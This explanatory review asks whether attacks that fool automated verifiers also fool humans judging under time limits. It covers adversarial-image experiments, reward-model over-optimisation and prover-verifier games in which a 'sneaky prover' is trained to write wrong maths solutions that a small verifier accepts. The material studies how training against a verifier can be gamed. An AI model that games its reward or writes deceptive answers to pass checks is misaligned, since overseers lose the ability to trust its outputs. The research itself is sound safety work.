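# Whether attacks on automated verifiers also fool people who judge under a time limit

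## What it means for an attack to carry over from a machine to a person

A verifier is a model that scores how likely a proposed solution is to be correct. Developers of large language models use verifiers to mark work that nobody has time to mark by hand, such as mathematical solutions, code and answers to questions. A model whose training reward depends on a verifier's score can learn to write wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Since 2018, a handful of experiments have tested whether material built to fool a machine also fools people, especially people who have only seconds or minutes to judge it.

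Whether attacks carry over affects how much a human check adds to a machine check. A human check is worthwhile if people catch most of the wrong answers the verifier accepts, but it adds little safety if the same answers fool them. The published numbers are easy to misread, though, because "it fools people too" can describe several different findings.

### Why a small model does the checking

The plainest reason to automate code review is volume. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI write that coding systems soon produce more code than people can review thoroughly. By October 2025 the company's automated reviewer handled more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside users. Checking can also take less computation than writing, because finding a correct change may take a long search, while one well-chosen test can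 show that a change is wrong. When they gave the reviewer a small fraction of the computation that the writer had used, it still caught a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. But the reviewer and the writer are the same underlying model, so this is better evidence that checking takes little computation than that a small model can check a large one.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used judges weaker than the models they judged. In one pairing, Claude Opus 4.5 judged puzzle solutions by its successor, Opus 4.6. Working alone, Opus 4.5 solved 29% of the puzzles and Opus 4.6 about 60%. The paper describes a choice between two flawed sources of labels. Human labels are expensive, and developers usually collect them in advance, so they fit the model less well as training changes it. Machine labels are cheap and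 available immediately, but a model under training can exploit their weaknesses.

The strength a checker needs seems to depend on the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on a broad multiple-choice exam, models of equal size from different families checked one another as well as a much stronger model did. On trivia questions, the stronger model was a better checker, presumably because a checker that doesn't know the fact cannot spot the error.

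None of this yet involves people. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes the step from small models to people. To get a large model to write mathematics that a person could check, the researchers trained it as a "prover", which writes solutions, against a much smaller verifier. They give three reasons for using the small model in place of people. First, models already help to judge other models' output, which scales better than human judgement alone. Second, an experimenter can vary the gap in computing power between prover and verifier and observe the effect. Third, where human feedback on advanced systems runs short, solutions that a weaker model can verify may also be easier for people to follow.

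Only the last of those reasons concerns people, and it is offered only as a possibility. The idea is that a small model and a hurried person are both limited judges of a more capable writer. But a small model can process a whole solution in a moment and still get the arithmetic wrong, while a person who can do the arithmetic may run out of time before reading it all. Only tests on people can settle whether an answer that exploits one limit also exploits the other, and such tests are rare. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), a follow-up to the work of Kirchner and colleagues, left human evaluation for later.

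### How a score comes apart from what it measures

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a procedure scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. A simple program can produce the score by comparing the final answer with a known one. Where no such program exists, developers often use a reward model, which has learned from people's comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. A verifier also scores outputs, but for correctness.

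A reward model only approximates the judgement it replaces. A model optimised hard enough for a high score will produce outputs that the reward model overrates. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

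Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the humans, and smaller reward models learned from its verdicts. The experimenters then optimised against a small model and watched the gold score, which rose and later fell. Their simplest method draws *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. For that method the change in gold score, *R*, followed the curve

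*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* says how far the selection has moved the outputs away from what the model would ordinarily write (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The constant α captures the early gain and β the rate at which the small model's faults eat into it. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and by *d* = α/β the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. No person judged anything in this experiment, so it shows how a weak machine judge comes apart from a stronger one, and people enter only by analogy.

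*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a small calculation. A model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature that only the third answer has in abundance, so the three answers score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Anyone who inspected the model's usual output would think the reward sound, because it ranks the better of the two common answers higher. But if the model is optimised against this reward without restraint, it ends up giving only the third answer, and average quality drops from 0.74 to 0.40.

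As in that example, wrong answers that a verifier accepts can turn up as a by-product of ordinary training, without anyone intending to deceive. Researchers can also produce them on purpose. Kirchner and colleagues trained a helpful prover, rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a sneaky prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

### Attacks and ordinary errors

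An attack here is an output optimised to make a particular judge accept something wrong. A sneaky prover has had feedback from only one verifier, so its tricks are not guaranteed to work on another judge.

The vocabulary comes from computer vision, where a small change to a photograph can make a classifier mistake a school bus for an ostrich. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) explains that an attack is defined by causing a mistake, whether a machine or a person makes it. The paper is correcting a common belief that these images are, by definition, ones that machines get wrong and people get right, which would rule out an attack that works on people before any experiment began.

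An attack transfers when it was built against one judge but also raises another judge's error rate above its usual level. Transfer is common between image classifiers. Elsayed and colleagues cite earlier work in which optimising an image to fool five models made it more likely to fool a sixth that was not used to create it.

Measuring transfer requires a rate and something to compare it with. The false acceptance rate, which papers often call the "false positive rate", is the share of wrong outputs that a judge calls correct. False acceptances do more harm in training than false rejections because, as Elasky and colleagues point out, accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning earns a reward, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A judge who rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero, so a reader also needs to know how many correct answers the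 judge rejected.

The comparison is with a matched control, an ordinary wrong output that resembles the attack as closely as possible but wasn't optimised to fool anyone. For images, Elsayed and colleagues turned the attack pattern upside down before adding it to the photograph, which disturbs the picture about as much but stops the pattern from working as an attack.

Controls are harder to choose for text. An experimenter can match the problem, the length and the style, but must also decide how subtle the control's error should be. If attacks work by making errors smaller and harder to see, equally subtle controls remove the effect under study. If the controls are blatant nonsense, almost any competent wrong answer will look like a successful attack. A reasonable compromise is to use wrong answers that the same model wrote to the same problems before anyone trained it to deceive, because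 a reviewer would have faced those errors without the attack.

### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose a sneaky prover writes 100 wrong solutions. The verifier accepts 80 of them, and people who read the same 100 accept 20. Those people also accept 15 of 100 matched controls.

"The attack fools people" may just mean that people sometimes accept the wrong answers it produces. They do so here 20 times in 100, but that finding is nearly worthless because people accept some wrong answers whoever writes them. A stronger claim is that the attack fools people more often than ordinary errors do. People accept ordinary errors 15 times in 100, so the transfer effect is 5 percentage points. The verifier's figure of 80 is not part of this calculation.

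Even the 5-point difference could be due to chance. If each solution gets one independent judgement, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5.5 to +15.5 points, which includes zero. An experiment would need about 900 solutions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point effect.

The most demanding claim is that the same individual solutions fool both judges. The total number of attacks each judge accepted cannot show this. The verifier accepted 80 of the 100 attacks and people accepted 20. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 16 of those 20 would also have fooled the verifier by chance, so only an overlap clearly above 16 would suggest a shared weakness. With an overlap of 19, for example, people would have accepted 24% of the attacks that fooled the verifier but only 5% of the rest.

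This claim and the one about ordinary errors can each be true without the other. Training against a verifier might make every solution longer and more tiring to read, so that people do worse across the board, with no link between the items that fool them and the items that fool the verifier. Or people and the verifier might misjudge the same solutions only because the underlying problems are hard, in which case ordinary errors would show the same overlap and the optimisation would have contributed nothing to it.

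### What the clock does to a judge

A judge with little time reads less. Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to check each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They were told that they might not get through everything, that this was by design, and that they should make their best guess if time ran out. They probably relied on whatever they could notice immediately, such as a tidy layout, a confident tone or a final number of about the right size. This is a guess, because the experiment measured verdicts and response times, not the cues people used.

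Experimenters have a good technical reason to impose a time limit anyway. Careful people with unlimited time may catch every error in both groups, leaving no difference to measure. Elsayed and colleagues flashed their pictures for about a fifteenth of a second so that people would make some mistakes even on untouched photographs, and small effects could then show up as changes in accuracy. They also had a reason specific to vision. A brief glimpse leaves the brain little time for later processing, in which signals travel back from higher areas to lower ones, so the brain behaves more like the networks that the images were built to fool. The design makes transfer more likely, which is reasonable in a first search for an effect but matters when estimating how large the effect is in ordinary life.

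A time limit can also hide an effect. Suppose that in the invented example people run out of time on a fifth of the solutions in each group and decide those by coin toss. They would accept more attacks (26 instead of 20) but also more controls (22 instead of 15), so the transfer effect would shrink from 5 points to 4.

The other reason for a limit is realism, since many people who rate model outputs for a living work against a timer. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* quotes a newspaper interview with a rater of Google's Gemini models whose time to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words was cut from 30 minutes to 15. For Bard, Gemini's predecessor, Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* relays a Bloomberg report of limits as short as three minutes. The pressure does not seem to have eased.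 In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor describes a client who cut the time for each task and withheld pay for overruns. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) mentions a journalist's interviews with more than 30 such workers, nearly all of whom described rising demands and less time per task.

These are workers' own accounts, some of them anonymous, and they do not establish an average, though they agree on the direction. The workers describe having minutes, while the experiments allowed seconds or less. The Gemini rater's job also included looking things up, which the instructions in the mathematics experiment forbade. A 45-second limit is therefore a harsher test than the working conditions it resembles. A person who accepts 20 attacks in 100 at that speed might accept 5 with ten minutes for each, or might still accept 20. An experimenter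 can find out which only by varying the time limit.

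## Adversarial images shown briefly and at length

Researchers have shown people adversarial images both briefly and at length. An adversarial image is usually a photograph altered slightly so that an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, picks the wrong category. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues tested the usual view that such alterations had no effect on people. Later experimenters have shown the images for longer, altered them less or used different networks to make them, and some of their results are evidence against the 2018 study's conclusion about viewing time.

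### Attacking ten networks to reach a human viewer

An attacker with full access to a network can calculate how each pixel affects the network's output, nudge every pixel in the most damaging direction, and repeat until the network changes its answer. Nobody can do that calculation for a brain. Elsayed and colleagues instead attacked ten networks together, because attacks built that way transfer better. They combined the networks' outputs as a geometric mean:

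*P*(*y* | *X*) ∝ [*P*₁(*y* | *X*) × *P*₂(*y* | *X*) × … × *P*₁₀(*y* | *X*)]^(1/10)

Here *P*₁(*y* | *X*) is the probability that the first network gives to category *y* for picture *X*, and likewise for the other networks. A single low value can lower a geometric mean much more than an ordinary average. If nine networks give the wrong category a probability of 0.9 and the tenth gives it 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the geometric mean, before rescaling, is only 0.46. The attack therefore had to work even on the networks that were hardest to fool. The researchers also kept only the pictures that fooled all ten.

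They also added a layer that imitates the retina. Human vision is sharp at the centre of gaze and blurred towards the edges, so fine detail near the border of a picture might affect a network but be invisible to a person looking at the middle. The layer blurred each part of the picture as much as an eye would, using measurements from macaques and the distance between the viewer and the screen.

The photographs came from ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories include dog breeds that most people could not name. Elsayed and colleagues merged some of these categories into six familiar ones and arranged them in three pairs: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages. Each attack altered a picture to get it classified as the other category in its pair, changing any brightness value by at most 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. People could see an alteration of that size, but the researchers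 judged that a cat would still look like a cat to anyone with time to look.

Thirty-eight people each sat 61 centimetres from a screen and looked at a cross before a picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten random high-contrast patterns followed, for 20 milliseconds each. Psychologists use such patterns, called masks, because the brain otherwise keeps processing a picture after it disappears. The viewer then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Each person did this between 140 and 950 times.

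### What the two controls rule out

If people make more mistakes on attacked pictures, this may be only because the visible pattern laid over the photograph makes it harder to see, as a dirty lens would.

The flipped control deals with this because the upside-down pattern is just as strong but no longer lines up with the animal underneath. Elsayed and colleagues checked the control on two networks that had not been used to build the attacks. The real attacks fooled those networks on 57% to 89% of pictures, depending on the network and the category, while the flipped patterns fooled them on at most 1.5%. One network's training had included attacked images, which is supposed to make a network harder to fool, but it did slightly worse than the other.

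Comparing the attack with a flipped version of the same pattern doesn't rule out one other explanation. The upright pattern may cover a cat's ears and eyes, while the flipped one alters the background. Viewers would then make more mistakes with the upright pattern because it hid the features that identify a cat, even though nothing in the picture looked like a dog.

For this reason the experiment also had trials on which neither answer was right. For example, viewers had to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane, altered with a pattern that made networks classify it as a dog. If the pattern only spoiled the picture, the answers should split evenly. A lean towards "dog" means that the pattern itself looks a little like a dog to people. These trials used a slightly stronger alteration of up to 40 brightness levels, and the pictures had to fool only seven of the ten networks.

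People leaned towards the category the attack targeted. The effect was above chance in all three pairs, strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. This is the best evidence in the 2018 experiment because it shows that the attack shifted people's choices in the same direction as the networks' choices.

When the right answer was available, most people were less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones: 29 of 35 for cats and dogs, 19 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 21 of 32 for vegetables. These counts include any effect of poor picture quality. In the same order, 22 of 35, 16 of 24 and 23 of 32 people were less accurate on attacked pictures than on the flipped control. If the attack and its flipped version were equally confusing, 22 or more of the 35 people would still do worse on the attacked pictures by chance about 9% of the time, so the count for cats and dogs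 is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is clearer in averages over all the trials, where the difference was highly significant for cats and dogs and for vegetables, and borderline for spiders and snakes.

Five years later, several of the same researchers returned to these data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). They reported that errors rose by between 4 and 9 percentage points over the flipped control. Because the control was matched, this is transfer in the strict sense, but the effect is far smaller than on the two held-out networks, which the same attacks fooled more than half the time.

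### Did more time protect people?

In the 2018 paper by Elsayed and colleagues, the adversarial images fooled people who saw them briefly but not people who had unlimited time. The researchers suggested that a longer look lets the brain's feedback connections correct a first impression. They also acknowledged that people with unlimited time might be just as vulnerable to some other attack, and that these images might fail to fool them only because the networks used to build the images have no such feedback.

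The evidence for a contrast between brief and long viewing was weak. After the experiment, 13 people answered an email survey about a single picture, a spider that hurried viewers often took for a snake. For the other pictures, the researchers relied on their own judgment and invited readers to look at the printed examples. They had also chosen the size of the alteration so that an unhurried viewer would still see the original category, so the finding partly reflects how they made the images.

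Response times in the main experiment give another, ambiguous hint about whether a moment's thought helps. When Elsayed and colleagues sorted the answers to the aeroplane-type pictures by speed, the lean towards the attacker's category was significant among the quickest answers but not among the slowest. However, the picture vanished after 63 milliseconds for everybody, so slow responders had seen no more of it than fast ones. The researchers suggested that people answered quickly when the pattern had convinced them, in which case their speed resulted from the attack's success.

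Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat-and-dog task with no time limit. Fifty people recruited online gave the wrong answer on 13.5% of attacked pictures and 8.9% of control pictures. The gap of 4.6 points is within the range of 4 to 9 points for the flashed pictures, so the effect persisted without the limit.

The flashed pictures covered three pairs of categories and people saw them in a darkened laboratory, while the untimed test covered one pair and people took it on their own screens, so the results don't establish that time makes no difference. An error rate near 9% on cats and dogs without a time limit also suggests that the alterations hid much of the image or that some participants were careless. Veerabadran and colleagues treated the result as a warning about their own earlier work, because some of the 2018 effect may have come from patterns covering important parts of the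 animal.

### Smaller alterations and a different question

The researchers then shrank the alterations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels. People rarely misname a picture altered that little, so the researchers used a more sensitive test. They showed two versions of the same photograph side by side until the viewer chose which looked more like a cat, for example.

In one experiment, people compared two versions of a photograph of the category in question, one altered to look more typical to the networks and the other less typical. In another, they compared an attack on a photograph of something else with the same attack flipped left to right. A third design used two attacks on one photograph, of an omelette for example, each aimed at a different category. People chose the version that looked more like the first category in some blocks of trials and more like the second in others. A general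 preference for the sharper or less damaged picture would produce the same choice both times, so it could not explain choices that changed with the category.

People's choices followed the networks in all three experiments. On average, they picked the expected version 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment, and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. Larger alterations had larger effects, but even a change of 2 levels in 255 produced a reliable preference. At that smallest change in the two-attack experiment, people made the expected choice about 52% of the time, compared with 85% for a network that had not been used to build the attacks.

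The effect exists without a time limit, but it is tiny. Each experiment had nearly 400 participants who made 96 scored choices each, enough to detect a preference too small for any individual to notice. The question participants were asked matters as much as the size of the effect, because nobody who picked the more cat-like omelette believed it was a cat. A comparable test for mathematics would show people two wrong solutions and ask which looked more correct. A consistent preference would not tell us how often people accept either one.

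### Guessing which mistake the machine made

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested how well people can make sense of images that were not designed for human viewers. They ran eight online experiments without a time limit. They told most participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess those answers.

Many of these pictures were abstract patterns that a network confidently recognised as an object, such as a baseball or a bagel. They were not made from an original photograph, so there is no alteration to measure. Others were existing images with visible changes. These changes affected up to 14% of the pixels in a handwritten digit, or a patch near one corner that covered about 2% of a photograph.

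In the first experiment, people chose the machine's label over a random alternative 74% of the time. In most of the others, Zhou and Firestone reported the percentage of participants who did better than chance, which was usually more than 80% and sometimes more than 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure makes weak agreement look strong. With 48 labels to choose from, a participant who matched the machine on 2 of 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it, as did one who matched it on all 48. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that blindfolded participants would score about 45% on this measure, and then worked out the average agreement in each experiment.

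| Pictures | What people chose between | Average match with the machine | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | The machine's label and a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | The machine's first and second choices | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels, guessing the machine's | 10% | 2% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels, naming the picture themselves | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static | Eight pictures for one label | 29% | 12.5% |
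| Altered handwritten digits | The nine other digits | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with an altered patch | The machine's label and a random one | 73% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces | The machine's label and a random one | 60% | 50% |

Agreement was above chance throughout, and with 48 labels it was about five times chance. Yet none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the network on as many as half of the pictures. Agreement also varied greatly from picture to picture. Some pictures looked like the object the network had named, such as a chain-link fence, but people did no better than chance on 21 of the 48.

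Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were eliminating implausible labels, so they made the alternatives harder to rule out. For example, the network classified a picture of a glowing orange curve as a volcano, which is easier to guess when the other labels are random than when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". With four random options, people matched the network 50% of the time on a set of ten such pictures. When all the options shared some visible feature with the picture, they matched it only 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The network had picked its label with more than 99% confidence from 1,000 categories, which included all of these similar alternatives.

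Another of their experiments used 20 pictures selected because at least nine of ten networks gave them the same confident label. When the alternative labels were tempting, people chose the networks' label less often than they would have by guessing. The pictures were abstract patterns, not altered photographs, so the result does not refute the 2018 experiment. It does show that an attack that fools many networks will not necessarily fool people.

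Zhou and Firestone had acknowledged that guessing a label differs from seeing an object. They compared guessing the label to noticing that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one. The difference matters to anyone relying on human review, because being able to guess which wrong answer would fool the machine makes a reviewer a better safeguard. The experiments measured whether people could understand the machine's mistake, but most did not test whether people would make it themselves.

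### Attacks built with sturdier networks

By far the largest effects came from building the attack with a network that had undergone adversarial training. In this kind of training, developers repeatedly produce attacked versions of the training pictures and teach the network to classify them correctly. The network becomes harder to fool with faint, meaningless-looking patterns, so a successful attack has to change the picture in other ways, which often look meaningful to people.

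Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested adversarial images on 119 people recruited online. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no mask after it, and then chose among nine animal categories with no deadline. At the largest alteration in the main comparison, about 90% of answers did not name the animal in the original photograph. When an attack targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. These figures are corrected for inattentive answers. Attacks of the same size built with an ordinary network, rather than a robustified one, had almost no effect.

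Larger alterations do not explain why these effects were so much bigger than those of 2018, because the alterations in the two studies were of broadly similar strength. Gaziv and colleagues limited the total change to the picture, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Their limit of 30, with brightness running from 0 to 1, corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels on the 255-level scale. Elsayed and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 32 levels. The two limits are not equivalent, because a limit on the total lets an attack concentrate its changes in a few places.

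Follow-up tests gave largely the same results at exposures from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Even 800 milliseconds is short, but it is more than ten times the exposure in the 2018 experiment, and there was no mask.

The attack may have turned the picture into a picture of something else. To guard against this, Elsayed and colleagues used the judgement of unhurried viewers to settle what a picture showed. Gaziv and colleagues counted any answer that differed from the original photograph's category as a disruption. If most people who look at an altered dog say "bird", it is not clear that they are wrong, so it is awkward to call their answer a false acceptance. Gaziv and colleagues did show that the effect was hard to get by cruder means, since blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit on the size of the change, did not make people name that animal. The robust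 network could create the animal's appearance with an unusually small change, which is a remarkable result about vision.

Such results encouraged the idea that robust networks process images roughly as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this idea by using an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each of which one network confidently placed in one category and a second network in another. Sixty people then chose between the two categories with no time limit. They mostly agreed with one another, and the majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time. Each of the four networks predicted it on 48.6% to 51.3% of trials, no better than chance.

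The networks' average agreement of 50% with people was fixed by the test's design. On every picture, two networks gave opposite answers and people had to choose between them, so exactly one of the two matched each person's choice. The average over the four networks therefore had to be 50%, however human-like they were as a group. The figures do show that no network stood out as more human-like than the others. A fairer measure comes from 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. They matched people's answers 67% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81% of the time. The pictures were deliberately hard cases, so the gap may well be smaller on everyday photographs.

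Reznik and colleagues conclude that an attack can transfer because two judges overlap in part, and that such transfer is little evidence of how they compare elsewhere. This applies well beyond vision. Brain-scan research has also reported a difference between robustified and standard networks. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used recorded responses from brain areas that favour faces, bodies and scenes, and mostly studied alterations too faint for people to see. It did not test whether people misname the pictures, so it adds evidence about similarity but not about deception.

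### From a glimpsed picture to a page of working

In these experiments, viewing time mattered less than the title of the 2018 paper suggests. A short, masked exposure made an effect easy to measure, but a similar gap in errors appeared in the untimed cat-and-dog test, and an eightfold change in viewing time barely changed the effect of attacks built with robust networks. Changing only the network mattered much more, raising the effect on people from almost none to about 90%.

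The kind of similarity that matters is harder to identify. Copying the eye closely seems unnecessary. Elsayed and colleagues thought the retina layer was important after examining a single cat picture, but Veerabadran and colleagues did not find a reliably strong benefit from it. They also compared attacks from two families of network. Convolutional networks are loosely modelled on the visual system and apply the same small filters across a picture, while self-attention networks come from language processing and relate distant parts of a picture directly. When people saw attacks from the two families side by side, they more often judged the self-attention version closer to the target category, although that family resembles the brain less. Its alterations tended to follow edges and contours, and human vision uses edges.

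The best explanation is that attacks carry over when both judges rely on the same cues. Some of these cues are informative. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of these findings, describes an experiment in which networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary new pictures well. When the experimenters removed the fragile features from the training pictures, the networks became harder to fool but also less accurate. In text, a tidy layout or confident tone may sway a hurried reader, and because these features often accompany correct work, a small verifier may reward them too.

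If that parallel holds, training a verifier to resist simple tricks could leave only the attacks that also persuade people, as happened with images. The image experiments cannot confirm this conjecture, because the two tasks differ in almost every respect that matters.

A viewer takes in a whole picture at once, while a reader goes through a solution line by line. Flashing a picture for 63 milliseconds and then masking it lets the eye receive the whole picture but limits how far the brain can process it, and leaves no time for deliberate reasoning. A limit of 45 seconds, about 700 times as long, mostly restricts how many steps a person can read and check. It leaves time for some deliberate reasoning, but perhaps not enough to reach the faulty line.

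The attacks also differ. An image attack spreads thousands of small changes over a picture, and each can be too faint to notice. A wrong solution consists of words and numbers that the reader can see, and its error may be in a single step. The 2018 attacks were also calculated directly from ten networks and then filtered to keep only the pictures that fooled all ten, while a sneaky prover is trained on a single verifier's scores.

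Human judgement decides whether an altered photograph still shows a cat, so an attack that convinces everyone has arguably changed the correct answer. Whether a sum is right doesn't depend on what people believe, which makes text a cleaner test of whether an attack causes mistakes. However, a matched control is harder to build for text because there is no pattern to turn upside down. Unlike viewers of a flashed picture, readers can also redo a line of arithmetic, if they notice a reason to doubt it and still have some of their 45 seconds left.

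## How a model was trained to write wrong maths that a small verifier accepts

Kirchner and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family as both prover and verifier, and worked with school maths problems. They needed the sneaky prover because a verifier trained only on unintentional mistakes is easy to fool.

### The game behind the training

This training adapts a game from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The game is based on an idea from theoretical computer science, where a proof can be an exchange between a powerful, untrusted prover and a trusted verifier with little computing power. In the 2021 version, the question has a yes-or-no answer. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that is wrong. The prover's best strategy is therefore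 to help the verifier when the correct answer is yes and to mislead it when the correct answer is no.

A good verifier in this game needs to be both complete and sound. It is complete if some prover can convince it whenever the true answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the true answer is no.

Anil and colleagues found that the order of play matters a great deal. If the prover fixes its strategy first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information, because the verifier would adapt to any pattern in them. If the verifier sees the particular question before fixing its strategy, it can earn full reward by giving that question's answer without learning to read a proof. The game works when the verifier first commits to a general way of reading proofs and the prover then looks for the most persuasive reply. If a complete and sound way of reading proofs exists,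 the verifier can do no better than adopt it.

Their experiments were tiny. In one, a picture of 10 by 10 squares contained a plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier could look at only part of the picture, so it used the prover's message to choose where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and went on training the prover against it. The verifier rejected every false claim, and still rejected nearly all of them when they optimised the messages directly. A verifier that had trained alongside a cooperative prover accepted every false claim.

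A maths problem has many possible answers, so Kirchner and colleagues had the prover write a whole solution and the verifier score it. They also relaxed the soundness requirement, so that the verifier only had to resist provers from the same model family as the helpful one and, in practice, only the attacks that limited training could find. They proved a version of the 2021 result for their game, but the proof assumes the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, and training a neural network is not guaranteed to reach the ideal outcome.

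Both teams let the prover send only one message before the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) argue in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that this format has theoretical limits. They prove that the 2021 guarantee fails once the players' strategies are less restricted. A verifier that can ask follow-up questions should in principle be able to check a much wider class of problems, and so, presumably, should a person who can question the prover.

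### One round, step by step

The problems came from a standard collection of school word problems, which Kirchner and colleagues enlarged with ChatGPT. They trained the prover on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half. A program compared each solution's final answer with the answer key. "Wrong" therefore means that the final number was wrong, and a solution with faulty reasoning counted as right if its final number was right.

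Both models began with a little training on maths text, including derivations written by people. The verifier in the main experiment was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computation used in each model's original training.

Each round starts with the verifier. In round 0 it learns from solutions that the prover wrote before the game began, so the wrong ones contain only ordinary errors. It reads a right and a wrong solution to the same problem and gives each a score, *V*. The gap between the scores implies a probability that the right one is better:

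*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*V*(right) − *V*(wrong)))

Training raises this probability. If the right solution scores 2 and the wrong one 1, the probability is 73%, and training pushes mildly to widen the gap. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the push is much stronger. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both scores would not change it. A small penalty on large scores keeps them centred on zero.

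The verifier then stays fixed while the prover trains. For each problem, the prover receives randomly chosen instructions to write either a correct solution or a subtly flawed one. It writes a batch of solutions, the verifier scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the solutions that earn more reward more likely. A small penalty keeps the prover from drifting too far from how it wrote at the start. In the main experiment, a round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones.

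The helpful and sneaky provers are therefore the same model given different instructions. Towards the end of each round, the helpful solutions became less accurate. Kirchner and colleagues thought this might be because the two roles share all their weights, so learning to be wrong in one role also made the model less accurate in the other.

For the next round, both models are reset to their starting weights, and only the pool of solutions is kept. The new verifier is trained on solutions from the original model and from every earlier round's provers, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones from each, so the labelled examples now include tricks that fooled the last verifier. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), those tricks then stop being convincing and the prover has to find new ones. Training ends when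 the sneaky prover can no longer do so.

### What the sneaky prover earns

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards. The one that worked best compares each solution with the others in its batch. Suppose the prover, in the sneaky role, writes four solutions to one problem and the verifier scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. Subtracting the average, 0.5, gives centred scores of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. A solution above the average earns its centred score if it is wrong and the negative of that score if it is right. If the first solution is wrong and the second is right, they earn 1.5 and −0.5. Any solution at or below the average earns −1, whether right or wrong. In the helpful role, the signs for above-average solutions are reversed.

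The table shows what the same four solutions would receive under each reward. The "Role first" reward equals the verifier's score if a solution suits the role and −2 if it doesn't.

| Solution, in the sneaky role | Verifier's score | Best-working reward | Role first | Convincingness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Right | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

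The second and third rows show that, under the reward that worked best, a right solution that the verifier rates slightly above average earns more than a wrong one it rates below average, even though the prover was told to be wrong. This breaks a condition of the researchers' own theorem, which requires any solution that suits the role to earn more than any that doesn't. They broke it deliberately, so that the prover's first priority would be to convince the verifier and it would gain nothing from an unconvincing wrong answer.

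The role-first reward satisfies the condition but worked less well. The sneaky prover's answers quickly became wrong but were slow to become convincing. From round 1 to round 3, the number of training steps the sneaky prover needed to match the helpful one fell, so the verifier was becoming easier to fool. The number rose again only from round 5. The researchers suspected that the two roles had drifted into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style without checking the maths. They also said they might have chosen poor settings for this reward.

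The third reward is only the verifier's score. It assigns the model no role, so any fall in accuracy comes from over-optimisation rather than an instruction to deceive. Kirchner and colleagues ran each round until fewer than 20% of the model's answers were right.

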